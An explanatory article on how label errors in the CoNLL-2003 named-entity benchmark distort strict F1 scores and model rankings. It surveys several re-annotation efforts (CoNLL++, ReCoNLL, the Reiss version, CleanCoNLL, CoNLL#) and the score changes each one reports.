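# How label errors in named-entity benchmarks distort model scores, and how audits find them

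## How named-entity benchmarks are labelled and scored

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, organisation or location. Programs that turn documents into databases or answer questions from them often start with this step. Researchers measure how well a program does it by running the program on a benchmark, a fixed collection of texts in which people have already marked the names, and comparing its output with those marks. The marks, called gold labels, are treated as correct even when they are wrong.

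For English the best-known benchmark is CoNLL-2003, which takes its name from a competition at the 2003 Conference on Natural Language Learning. The organisers, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, illustrated the task with one short sentence of news:

> U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad.

In this sentence, "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" a person and "Baghdad" a location. Each is a mention, a stretch of one or more tokens that names an entity. A token is a word, number or punctuation mark that the software treats as one unit. The sentence has seven tokens, counting "U.N." as one and the full stop as another.

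### From marked names to token tags

Whether "official" belongs to the name is a matter of convention, set by written annotation guidelines. For CoNLL-2003, annotators at the University of Antwerp mostly followed the conventions of the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), an earlier series of competitions for English-language systems. Under the rulebook for the sixth conference, *Named Entity Task Definition* (1995), annotators leave titles and roles such as "Mr." and "President" outside a person's name, but tag an organisation that modifies the person's title, such as "Mips" in "Mips Vice President John Hime". They would therefore tag "U.N." but not "official". They also include "Co." in a company's name and leave newspapers such as the Wall Street Journal untagged.

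The 1995 rulebook also let annotators record doubt. They could mark a name as optional, list two acceptable types for it, or give a second acceptable boundary. The CoNLL-2003 files allow none of these options. Each token has exactly one entity tag, and only the annotator's choice counts as correct.

The tag O marks a token outside any name, I marks one inside a name, and B marks one that begins a name. I and B tags also give the name's type. On the competition's web page, CLiPS's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, the organisers put each token of the example on its own line, with its entity tag at the end. The copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, uses a variant of this scheme.

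| Token | Original tag (IOB1) | Hugging Face tag (IOB2) |
|---|---|---|
| U.N. | I-ORG | B-ORG |
| official | O | O |
| Ekeus | I-PER | B-PER |
| heads | O | O |
| for | O | O |
| Baghdad | I-LOC | B-LOC |
| . | O | O |

In the original files, B appears only where a name directly follows another of the same type, to show where the first one ends. In the variant, every name opens with B. This difference affects scores because an I-PER straight after an O normally opens a name in the original scheme but is illegal in the variant, where a scoring program must either repair or discard it. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, found one such sequence in a published correction of the CoNLL-2003 test set. Younes (2025), in *DeformAr*, a thesis on evaluating Arabic and English systems, lists undocumented scorer behaviour among the reasons researchers struggle to reproduce each other's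 results.

A single row of tags cannot mark a name inside another name. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder assumed that names never overlap, and where one name was inside another, the annotators usually marked only the outer one. "Florida Supreme Court" can be read as one organisation or as a place followed by an organisation, but the file can record only one of these readings.

### The CoNLL-2003 corpus

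The English texts are Reuters news stories from 1996. The training set (946 articles) and the development set (216 articles, used to tune a system before the final test) come from the end of August, and the test set (231 articles) comes from December. Annotators marked 35,089 mentions across the three sets, 5,648 of them in the test set. The organisers also released a German corpus, but most later work on label errors concerns the English one.

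There are four types: person (PER), location (LOC), organisation (ORG) and miscellaneous (MISC). The organisers added MISC to the MUC types to cover every name that did not fit the other three. It includes events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally and adjectives such as "Italian". The 1995 MUC rules left "American" in "American exporters" untagged, so annotators who learned one set of rules would make mistakes under the other.

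The test set is an unusual sample of news. Rueda and colleagues sorted its 231 documents by hand and found 101 on sport, 67 on the economy and 63 on world events. Only 139 are articles in ordinary prose, while 73 consist of a headline and table data, such as football scores and share prices, and 19 mix prose and table data. Many names therefore have no surrounding sentence to help an annotator or a model classify them.

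Sixteen systems entered in 2003, and the best scored 88.76 on the organisers' measure. A baseline that recognised only names that had a single type in the training data scored 59.61. When Rueda and colleagues reran three leading models for their 2024 paper, the best scored 94.44 on the same labels.

### Precision, recall and strict F1

Scoring starts with three counts. A true positive is a mention in the system's output that matches a gold label. A false positive is a mention in the output with no matching gold label, and a false negative is a gold label that the output fails to match. Write TP, FP and FN for the totals over the whole test set. Then

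precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the system's mentions that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold mentions that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a system that misses most names gets a low F1 even if the few it finds are correct. The best system of 2003 had a precision of 88.99% and a recall of 88.54%, which gives the F1 of 88.76 above.

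A model's score depends on what counts as a match. In CoNLL-2003, a predicted mention is correct only if its boundaries and type both match the gold label exactly, and F1 computed under this rule is called strict F1. Token-level scoring instead gives credit for each token that has the right type. The table shows both scores for five possible outputs on the example sentence.

| System output | TP | FP | FN | Strict F1 | Token-level F1 |
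|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three names correct | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "U.N. official" as ORG, rest correct | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| "U.N." missed, rest correct | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Baghdad" as ORG, rest correct | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "official" as an extra PER, rest correct | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

(The counts of TP, FP and FN are those for strict scoring.)

In the second and third rows, a system that finds the United Nations but includes one word too many scores 0.67 under strict F1, while a system that misses it altogether scores 0.80. The near miss counts as two errors, a false positive for "U.N. official" and a false negative for "U.N.". Token-level scoring reverses the ranking. Neither ranking is obviously the true one, though a user who wanted to know which organisations appear in the news would surely prefer the near miss.

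Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens tagged correctly, is a worse measure than either. In this example, a system that tagged every token O would get four of the seven tokens right but find no names, so its strict F1 would be zero.

Published F1 scores sometimes include a margin of error. The 2003 organisers estimated theirs by drawing 250 random samples of sentences from each system's output and measuring how much the score varied. The winner's margin was about 0.7 points either way. This accounts for chance in which sentences ended up in the test set, but not for mistakes in the gold labels, because every sample is scored against the same labels.

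### Scoring a model that writes its answer

Older systems tag each token, so their output automatically lines up with the gold file. A large language model writes text instead, and evaluators have to convert that text into entity mentions before scoring it.

How much this step matters depends heavily on the format. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models (trained them further on labelled examples) to answer in each of five formats, and averaged the models' F1 on CoNLL-2003. Here are the formats, applied to the example sentence.

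| Format | What the model writes | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets in the sentence | `[U.N. ORG] official [Ekeus PER] heads for [Baghdad LOC].` | 93.59 |
| XML tags in the sentence | `<ORG>U.N.</ORG> official <PER>Ekeus</PER> heads for <LOC>Baghdad</LOC>.` | 93.36 |
| List with occurrence numbers | `{"text": "Baghdad", "label": "LOC", "occurrence_index": 1}`, and so on | 93.25 |
| Names grouped by type | `{"ORG": ["U.N."], "PER": ["Ekeus"], "LOC": ["Baghdad"], "MISC": []}` | 92.62 |
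| List with character positions | `{"text": "Baghdad", "label": "LOC", "start": 30, "end": 37}`, and so on | 61.62 |

Models score about 30 points lower with the last format, which requires them to count characters. Most of that loss must come from miscounting, since the format is unlikely to make them worse at recognising a city. Grouping names by type loses the position of each name in the sentence. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of Italian tasks, used another format, in which the model lists pairs such as "Bill Clinton$PER". It notes that one model may handle this format well and another very badly, regardless of how well they recognise people and organisations.

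A model that writes freely can also make errors that a tagger cannot. Zhan and colleagues give the examples of a footballer labelled "PLAYER", which is not one of the allowed types, and the name "Milan" added to a sentence that does not contain it. Both would count as false positives, and the footballer would also count as a false negative. After fine-tuning, the model whose mistakes they analysed made neither kind of error.

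Extracting the entities from a language model's answer can require elaborate rules. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, compared language models with older taggers on Japanese case reports and asked each language model for a list of entities in JSON, a standard data format. If the model reached its length limit partway through the list, they kept the complete entries and closed the list themselves. If they could not recover a list, they treated the answer as empty, so every gold mention in that sentence counted as a false negative. Their test sentences hold about 35 mentions each, so answers were usually long, and raising the length limit increased F1 by 0.052 to 0.085 with no change to the trained models.

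They also ignored position, matching mentions by type and wording within a sentence. This meant merging repeats, which cut the gold mentions from 15,119 to 12,919. A model that finds "Baghdad" once in a sentence that names it twice gets full credit under this rule but misses one mention under the CoNLL-2003 rule. They also reported a relaxed score that accepts a pair if one string contains the other, so "U.N. official" would match "U.N.". One of their older taggers scored 0.764 on the exact measure and 0.836 on the relaxed one. An F1 from a language model and an F1 from a tagger are comparable only if both were scored by the same rules.

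### Kinds of label error

Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, counted more than 1,300 incorrect labels among the 35,089 in CoNLL-2003. Whether a label is an error depends on the annotation guidelines, not common sense. For example, under the MUC rules that the annotators followed, "Japan" in a report on the national football team is a location, so a LOC label there is correct, however odd it looks.

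Most of the examples below come from Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CLEANCONLL*, who published a corrected version of the corpus.

The simplest error is an unlabelled entity, meaning one that the guidelines cover but the annotators failed to mark. One story mentions "the cities of Manaus, Sao Paulo and Rio de Janeiro", where Sao Paulo and Rio de Janeiro have LOC labels but Manaus has none.

A wrong-type label marks the correct span but gives it the wrong entity type. In a sentence about "UK bookmakers William Hill", the gold label for "William Hill" is PER. William Hill is a gambling company with a person's name, so a model that correctly predicts ORG is marked wrong.

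Spurious labels mark text that is not an entity. In "Green and black face paint completed his disguise", an annotator tagged "Green" as a person, probably because of the capital letter at the start of the sentence.

A boundary error starts or ends a label at the wrong token. For the garden products group "Arthur Yates and Co ltd", the original gold label stops at "Co". Rücker and Akbik extended it to include "ltd", which matches the old MUC rule that corporate designators belong to the name. Under strict F1, a model that gives the full name gets one false positive and one false negative against the original label, as does a model that labels "U.N. official" instead of "U.N."

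Some errors arise before annotation, when software splits the text into sentences and tokens. Rueda and colleagues point to a headline that appears in the file as two sentences, "Results of National Basketball" and "Association games on Friday". The break falls inside the league's name, so no single label can cover the whole name. Of the 59 sports documents in the test set that consist of tabular data, 43 have a false break between the 16th and 20th characters of the headline. Another 27 tokens in the test set are wrongly joined by a hyphen, as in "ALPINE SKIING-GOETCHL WINS WORLD CUP DOWNHILL", where the skier's surname is attached to the sport and cannot have its own PER tag.

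The last kind is inconsistency, where the same name has different labels in similar contexts. Rücker and Akbik found time zones such as "GMT" and "EST" labelled as entities in some places but not in others. In the corrected corpus that Reiss and colleagues released, they also found "Australia" labelled as a location in "the man who kicked Australia to defeat" and as an organisation in a sentence about a test match against Australia, though both refer to a national team. Either label might seem correct on its own, so a checker who looks at one sentence at a time will not notice the inconsistency.

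## What each kind of label error does to the score

A model that finds every name in a test set, with the right type and boundaries, should get a strict F1 of 100%. Real gold labels contain errors, so it will score lower, by an amount that depends on which mistakes the annotators made.

If annotators miss an entity that the model correctly tags, the model's prediction counts as a false positive. If they add a spurious label and the model correctly outputs nothing, the model gets a false negative. A label with the wrong type or wrong boundaries gives a correct model one of each. If a boundary error splits one name into two labels, the model's correct prediction results in one false positive and two false negatives.

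The sizes follow from the formula for F1, whose denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, is simply the number of mentions in the output plus the number in the gold file. Write N for the true mentions, m for those the annotators missed, s for spurious labels and w for labels with a wrong type or boundary. The perfect model outputs N mentions, the gold file holds N − m + s, and N − m − w of them match. Then

F1 = 2(N − m − w) / (2N − m + s)

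1 − F1 = (m + s + 2w) / (2N − m + s)

In the second line, which gives the loss, a wrong type or boundary counts twice, so it lowers the score about twice as much as a missing or spurious label. The table shows the score a perfect model would get if the annotators made 40 errors, all of one kind, in a text with 1,000 true mentions.

| Kind of error | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
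| 40 unlabelled entities | 96.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| 40 spurious labels | 100.0% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| 40 wrong types or boundaries | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

Precision below recall can therefore be a sign that a model is finding names the annotators missed. But a model that invents names produces the same pattern, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

### Two models and a thousand mentions

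Real gold files contain all these kinds of error. In a text with 1,000 true mentions, annotators might miss 40, give 30 the wrong type and add 10 spurious labels. The gold file would then hold 970 labels, of which 930 are right.

Model A makes no errors. It outputs all 1,000 mentions, and 930 match the benchmark labels, for a precision of 93.0%, a recall of 95.9% and an F1 of 94.4%. Model B finds the same 1,000 mentions but gets 50 types wrong. Twenty of these errors are on mentions that the annotators labelled correctly, and the other 30 repeat the annotators' type errors exactly. B therefore loses 20 matches and gains 30, for a total of 940 and an F1 of 95.4%. B scores one point higher than A on the benchmark, although against the true labels A scores 100% and B 95%.

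Three more models help explain the scores. Model C gets 50 entity types wrong, as B does, but at random. Model D is perfect except that it misses the same 40 entities the annotators missed. Model E copies the gold file.

| Model | Matches with gold | F1 on gold labels | F1 on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: perfect | 930 | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| B: 20 type errors of its own, 30 shared | 940 | 95.4% | 95.0% |
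| C: 50 type errors at random | about 884 | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| D: misses the annotators' 40 | 930 | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| E: copies the gold labels | 970 | 100.0% | 94.4% |

B and C are equally good, but their benchmark scores differ by almost six points purely because their errors fall in different places. A model that gets types wrong will outscore the perfect model whenever it repeats more of the annotators' type errors than it makes of its own. D makes no type errors but scores two points higher than A because it misses names that the annotators also missed, which would otherwise count as false positives.

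E and A are the same comparison with the output and the gold file swapped. Swapping them doesn't change F1, so a perfect model scored against these labels gets 94.4%, as do these labels scored against the truth.

### Errors that are independent of the model

C rarely makes the same errors as the annotators. The faulty labels lower the scores of A and C by between five and six points each, and the gap between them shrinks only slightly, from 5.0 points to 4.7. If all label errors had this effect, benchmark scores would be too low but the ranking would be about right.

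*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result of this sort for plain accuracy. It assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an item's true class, and that items of each class get the right label more often than any particular wrong one. The highest expected accuracy is then one minus the error rate, and only the perfect classifier reaches it. With two classes and a quarter of the labels wrong at random, the perfect classifier scores 75% on average and every other classifier scores less. Because the result concerns expected accuracy, a worse model can still score higher by chance on a small test set. The proof does not cover F1, though A and C behave as it would predict.

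If label errors are independent of model errors, an evaluator can even correct the score for them. In a two-class task, say the labels are wrong with probability n and the model with probability e. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured error rate is e + n − 2en, and anyone who knows n can solve for e. The corrected estimate is still less precise than one from perfect labels. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) asked how many noisy test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and found the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates. If the model and the labeller are each wrong 5% of the time, the variance of the estimate implies a ratio of about 2.2. The ratio rises as models improve, reaching about 16 for a model that errs 0.5% of the time and is scored on labels that are 6% wrong.

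This correction fails if the model's mistakes are not independent of the label errors. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives an example. When 6% of the labels are wrong, a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will have a measured error rate of 5.5% if all its mistakes coincide with label errors, and 6.5% if none do. A filter with a true rate of 1.0% can have a measured rate anywhere from 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter can appear 1.5 points better. Lam and Stork also derived bounds on the true error rate for this case, but Cormack and Kołcz describe them as wide.

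### How a model comes to share the annotators' errors

In named-entity recognition, model errors and label errors are often not independent, because most taggers learned the task from labels made by the same annotators who labeled the benchmark.

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, measured how readily a model learns such mistakes. They fine-tuned the same language model on different versions of the labels for 5,885 CoNLL-2003 training sentences, always testing it on corrected labels. The model reached an F1 of 94.0 when trained on corrected labels and 89.8 when trained on the original labels, which they put at 5.5% noise. When they added artificial errors to the corrected training labels at a similar rate (5.9%), with the same odds of confusing one type with another, F1 fell only to 93.7.

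The artificial errors depend only on the true class, which is the kind of error Chen and colleagues assumed. The annotators' errors depend on the text. In one of the benchmark's examples, crowd workers labelled "Swiss" as a location, an understandable mistake that other people will make in other sentences, whereas the simulation labelled "Grand Prix" as a location. A model can learn the pattern behind the crowd workers' mistake, but the simulated mistake doesn't follow one.

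Merdjanovska and colleagues trained some models for 100 passes through the data and compared their output at each stage with the noisy labels and the clean ones. With artificial errors, the output was closer to the clean labels at first, and the models memorised the errors only later, but with real errors it was closer to the noisy labels from the start.

Some of the 4.2-point loss probably reflects a change of convention, since Rücker and Akbik's corrected labels treat national sports teams as organisations more consistently than the originals. Even so, the experiment shows how a model comes to share errors with the test labels. The annotators' habits it learns in training lower its score on a clean test set but should raise it on the ordinary CoNLL-2003 test set, whose labels reflect the same habits.

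The best evidence on whether label errors affect stronger models more comes from images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had crowd workers check suspect labels in ten widely used test sets, including ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by subject. They then compared 34 models on only the ImageNet photographs where the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

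This reversal is less dramatic than it looks, because every photograph in that subset has a wrong original label. A model that matches the original label cannot also match the correction, so models that do well on one count tend to do badly on the other. Correcting the labels in the full ImageNet test left the ranking essentially unchanged. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 only if about 9% of the test photographs had a correctable label, rather than the 2.9% they found. They checked only the photographs that their software flagged, however, and an expert review found correctable errors in 3.2% of the rest, which would bring the true share to roughly 6%.

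Still, the larger models did reproduce more of the wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that these models fit every statistical pattern in the data, including systematic mistakes. They also suspect that designers, by keeping whatever raises the test score, have been selecting for models that imitate the labels. They did not test which explanation is right.

Language models may also pick up a benchmark's errors during pretraining, when they learn from huge collections of text that may include the benchmark itself. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT and two coding assistants, Copilot and WizardCoder, to reproduce the opening lines of the CoNLL-2003 training set, and ChatGPT included the labels. They distinguish between models that have seen a benchmark's guidelines, its raw text, or its annotations. A model that has read the guidelines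 may label "William Hill" correctly where the annotator did not, but one that has read the annotations may have learned to label it a person. Sainz and colleagues regard a test as completely invalid if the model has seen the test labels. If it has seen the training labels, they think it can still be compared fairly with conventionally trained taggers, but cannot be said to have done the task without examples.

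It is hard to establish how often this happens, since companies rarely publish their training data and a model may have been trained on a benchmark it can't recite. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions sampled from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, averaged over six models. The figure for entity benchmarks could be much lower, because an exam question is easier to remember than thousands of token tags.

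Shared errors are also hard to find, because an audit that reviews only disagreements between a model and the gold labels will miss them.

### Gaps smaller than the noise

Merdjanovska and colleagues define the noise in a set of labels as 100 minus the labels' F1 against a clean version. The original labels on their CoNLL-2003 training sentences have an F1 of 94.5, so a perfect model would also score 94.5 against them. The best model in Rueda and colleagues' comparison scored 94.44 on the test set. The near-match is partly a coincidence because the sentences are different, but leading models now score in the range where a perfect model would. Rücker and Akbik make a similar observation about the state of the art.

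In that range, a small lead doesn't reliably show which model is better. In the worked example, each extra match adds a tenth of a point, so a half-point lead amounts to five mentions. The leading model may have labeled those five correctly, or they may be among the 30 that the annotators mistyped, in which case it leads because it got them wrong. A model could gain up to 5.6 points on A just by reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

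A significance test does not correct for label errors, and a larger test set can make a wrong result look significant. Models A and B differ on 50 mentions, and B matches the gold label on 30 of them and A on 20. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so a careful evaluator would call it a tie. If the test set were five times larger with the same proportions of errors, the split would be 150 to 100. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 500, so the evaluator would confidently pick B, the wrong model.

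Label errors are less likely to change the ranking of systems when the gaps between their scores are large. Cormack and Kołcz note that in document search research, judges disagree a great deal about which documents are relevant, yet the ranking of systems barely depends on whose judgements evaluators use. Search systems have error rates of around 50%, so label errors are a minor part of the total. The 2003 competition was closer to this situation, with almost 30 points between the winner and the baseline. Label errors become a problem when models are about as accurate as the labels.

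Evaluators could publish a range instead of a single number. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, treats the true labels as unknown and derives estimates of accuracy, precision, recall and F-score for two-class tasks, with a margin of uncertainty for each. But the method needs a model of how the noisy labels depend on the true ones, and an evaluator would usually have to check many labels to build one.

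### Does annotator agreement cap the score?

Researchers often treat inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which independent annotators give the same label to the same text, as the highest score a model can reach. The intuition is that a machine cannot be expected to get right what people cannot agree on. According to *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), the works that claim agreement is an upper limit offer no proof. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found that claim in well-cited papers, university lectures and the slides for a standard textbook. Younes makes a weaker claim, that inconsistent annotation imposes a "glass ceiling" on performance.

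A model can score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. Suppose two annotators each choose correctly between two labels 90% of the time, and err independently. They agree 82% of the time, when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). A perfect model would score 90% against either annotator's labels, because only that annotator's mistakes lower its score, while the mistakes of both lower their agreement with each other.

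Richie and colleagues showed that an ordinary trained model can do this too. They simulated two annotators who labelled items yes or no with some randomness, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of their labels, and compared all three on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the classifier's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, and the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The classifier always picks the more likely answer, whereas an annotator sometimes picks the other one.

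They then tested less convenient conditions, giving the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, making them more or less consistent, adding randomness to the classifier, and hiding from it a factor that influenced the annotators. The classifier came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds widened its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. Most of its losses came when it both lacked the hidden factor and answered with some randomness. Annotator agreement did predict the classifier's score, with a correlation of 0.48 in the basic set-up, which may be why people mistake agreement for a limit on the score.

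These annotators are a toy example, but real systems have also scored above annotator agreement. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found 20 such systems in six papers, including one for entity recognition in clinical notes.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that a classifier that outperforms a reasonable model of a human may simply be learning the noise in the dataset. Its case study on detecting controversial topics concludes that researchers had exhausted a commonly used dataset and needed more labels to tell techniques apart.

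Both arguments seem right, but for different models. One model scores above the agreement rate because it is more consistent than any single annotator, and another because it has learned the annotators' shared habits. The limit that matters for a benchmark is the F1 of its gold labels against the truth. If a model's errors are independent of the label errors, it can exceed that F1 only by luck. If it makes the same errors, it can score up to 100%. In the worked example, a model that scores 94.4% might be perfect, but one that scores 96% cannot be.

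## What people found when they re-annotated the benchmarks

Between 2019 and 2024, six teams corrected some of the labels in CoNLL-2003. In the test set of 5,648 labels, one team found 99 errors and another found more than 500. Most of the difference comes from how thoroughly each team searched and what it counted as an error.

### Who checked what

Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019) made the narrowest search, while studying why taggers fail. In *Named Entity Recognition*, they ran five taggers on the test set and collected the 1,101 names that at least one tagger got wrong. They left out the MISC type because they found its definition too vague. Two teams, each with a linguist and a data scientist, took half the data each and then checked the other team's work. They changed a gold label only if everyone was sure it was wrong. They found no documentation of the original annotation,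 so they had to guess at some of its rules. Reiss and colleagues later counted 99 wrong labels among the 2019 findings.

Only Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) read every test sentence. For *CrossWeigh*, they hired five annotators, trained them on the MUC guidelines and gave each sentence to two of them. The annotators could use search engines and look at the surrounding paragraph. One entry in a shipping table read "Seagramd ace", with only the first word labelled. By comparing it with the rows around it, the annotators worked out that the whole phrase was a ship's name, and they confirmed that a vessel called Seagrand Ace exists. Pairs of annotators agreed 95.66% of the time. The team rechecked every sentence where the two annotators and the original label did not all match.

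They changed labels in 186 sentences, or 5.38% of the test set, and released the result as CoNLL++. Other researchers later gave the same name to a different dataset of newer articles. They did not repair bad token or sentence breaks, and they kept labels that looked odd but were consistent. For example, in fixtures such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE", the home team has a location label in all but one of more than 100 cases.

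In *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020) made a smaller set of corrections called ReCoNLL. They looked for test names that usually have a different label in the training set, or never have the same one, and corrected 65 test sentences and 14 training sentences by hand.

Reiss and colleagues searched the whole corpus, using groups of deliberately mediocre models to pick out suspect labels. One person reviewed each list and a second audited the decisions. Of the 3,182 labels they examined, 850 were wrong, and they found 470 more errors nearby, for a total of 1,320. They started with the labels that the most models disputed and stopped when fewer than one suspect in five was wrong, so the total is a minimum. They also repaired sentence and token breaks. *Data Cleaning Tools for Token Classification Tasks* (Muthuraman, Reiss and colleagues, 2021) announced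 a second release with further corrections, some suggested by users, so "the Reiss version" can mean either of two datasets.

Of the 1,320 errors, 421 were in the test set, where they made up 7.5% of the labels, compared with about 3% in the rest of the corpus. The test set may well have a higher error rate, but the search was also more likely to find errors there. The models had learned from the training set and rarely contradicted it, so they flagged only 4.5% of its labels, compared with 22.6% in the test set. Of the flagged training labels, 34% were wrong, compared with 23% of those flagged elsewhere, which suggests that many training errors went unnoticed.

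Rücker and Akbik started from the Reiss version. They worked out what each name referred to from its links to Wikipedia pages, then used models to look for remaining inconsistencies. They did all the manual annotation themselves. In the first round of checking, both judged every suspected error independently and agreed on 79.3%. They then refined their guidelines, and one of them did most of the rest, passing the 2.4% of cases that seemed doubtful to the other.

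CleanCoNLL changes the type of 1,832 mentions in the original corpus (5.2%), and another 625 mentions are new or have new boundaries (1.8%). Together these changes affect 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set, where they affect 14.2% of sentences. The number of location labels fell from 10,645 to 9,399 and the number of organisation labels rose from 9,323 to 10,492, partly because CleanCoNLL more consistently labels sports teams named after places as organisations.

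The 7.0% depends on a decision about adjectives that Rücker and Akbik made near the end. The Wikipedia links had turned many adjectives into organisations or locations. For instance, "Italian" in "Italian team mate" was originally labelled MISC but became an organisation because it linked to the national football team. Rücker and Akbik changed such adjectives back to MISC to stay closer to the original corpus. Before that, they had changed 14.9% of the labels, so this one decision roughly halved the apparent error rate.

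The most recent correction, CoNLL#, covers only the test set. Rueda and colleagues compared CoNLL++, ReCoNLL and the Reiss version, and where they differed, a graduate student trained in linguistics decided which was right. CoNLL# changes 457 of the original token labels, makes 5 splits in tokens that had run together, and repairs 27 hyphens and 70 sentence breaks (63 in the paper's summary table). Because Rueda and colleagues did not change the training data, they tried to follow the original annotation rules.

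These counts come in different units, which makes them easy to misread. Reiss and colleagues compared their test-set error rate of 6.16%, which excludes bad token and sentence breaks, with the 5.38% in CoNLL++. They attributed the difference to having read whole documents. But the first figure is a share of labels and the second is a share of sentences, so the difference means little.

CleanCoNLL and CoNLL++ can at least be compared by the share of test sentences changed. Rücker and Akbik changed 14.2% for CleanCoNLL, and Wang and colleagues, who had two people read every sentence, changed 5.38% for CoNLL++. Those two readers would have missed some errors, but probably not most of them, so much of the gap must come from new rules and from text repairs that Wang and colleagues had decided not to make.

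### How the scores moved

Each team then tested existing types of model on its corrected labels. The table gives F1 in points, and the last column is for the model that scored highest on the original labels.

| Corrected test set | Training labels | Change in F1 across models | Strongest model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 review of model errors | Original | +0.6 to +1.0 | 92.83 → 93.79 |
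| CoNLL++ | Original | +0.8 to +1.2 | 93.14 → 94.13 |
| ReCoNLL | Corrected | +0.8 to +0.9 | 93.03 → 93.78 |
| Reiss version | Original | −1.3 to −0.1 | 93.22 → 92.56 |
| Reiss version | Corrected | +0.6 to +0.8 | 93.22 → 94.04 |
| CleanCoNLL | Corrected | +1.4 to +3.2 | 93.94 → 96.98 |
| CoNLL# | Original | +2.3 to +2.7 | 94.44 → 97.10 |

The second column matters because the teams used two designs that measure different things. Some teams took models trained on the original labels and changed only the test set. This measures how many of the errors counted against a model were really errors in the labels. It is the right design for finding out whether a published system is better than its score suggests, but it is fair only if the corrected test set follows the same rules as the training data. Otherwise the model loses points for following the rules it was trained on.

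The other design is to retrain and test the models on corrected labels. This measures how well a type of model can learn the new annotation. It suits researchers who want a benchmark for future models, and it avoids the mismatch between training and test rules. But the experiment cannot separate the causes of the gain in score. The test set has fewer wrong labels, the model has better training examples, and the new rules may be easier to follow.

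Models can score lower on a corrected test set if its labels follow different rules from the training data, as happened with the Reiss version. When Wang and colleagues corrected the test set, all six of their models scored higher. When Reiss and colleagues corrected the same test set, every model that had learned from the original labels scored lower, including all 16 entries from the 2003 competition. Reiss and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the errors in the original test set and those in the training set. Rueda and colleagues give a more convincing explanation, that the Reiss version does not follow the original rules. It labels national teams and the home teams in fixtures as organisations, where the original labels have locations (whether the old labels were errors is open to argument). The test set has 41 such fixtures, and a model that had learned the old convention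 would get the home team wrong in nearly all of them.

Reiss and colleagues also ran the taggers Flair (2018) and Pooled Flair (2019), and Google's language model BERT (2018), in all four combinations of old and new labels.

| Model | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on corrected | Trained on corrected, tested on original | Trained on corrected, tested on corrected |
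|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 91.65 | 91.42 | 90.96 | 92.27 |
| Pooled Flair | 93.22 | 92.56 | 92.56 | 94.04 |
| BERT | 91.73 | 91.63 | 92.68 | 92.56 |

Both Flair models do best when the training and test labels come from the same version. Pooled Flair loses 0.66 points when its training labels are old and its test labels are new, and the same amount when they are reversed. BERT, however, does better with corrected training labels on both test sets. Since one of the three models behaves differently, firm conclusions about mismatched rules would be premature, but a mismatch does seem able to cancel out the benefit of several hundred corrections.

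CoNLL# is the best test of how much label errors had lowered the scores of published models, because its labeling rules are close to those of the training data. Rueda and colleagues tested three models on it. LUKE, a language model with special representations for entities, rose from 94.44 on the original test set to 97.10 on CoNLL#. ASP-T0-3B, a text-generating model with three billion parameters, rose from 93.88 to 96.50, and FLERT, a tagger that also reads the text around each sentence, rose from 93.64 to 95.98. If these figures are right, almost half of LUKE's apparent errors came from faults in the test set. Some of the gain may come from better input rather than better labels, because CoNLL# also removes false breaks in the middle of names.

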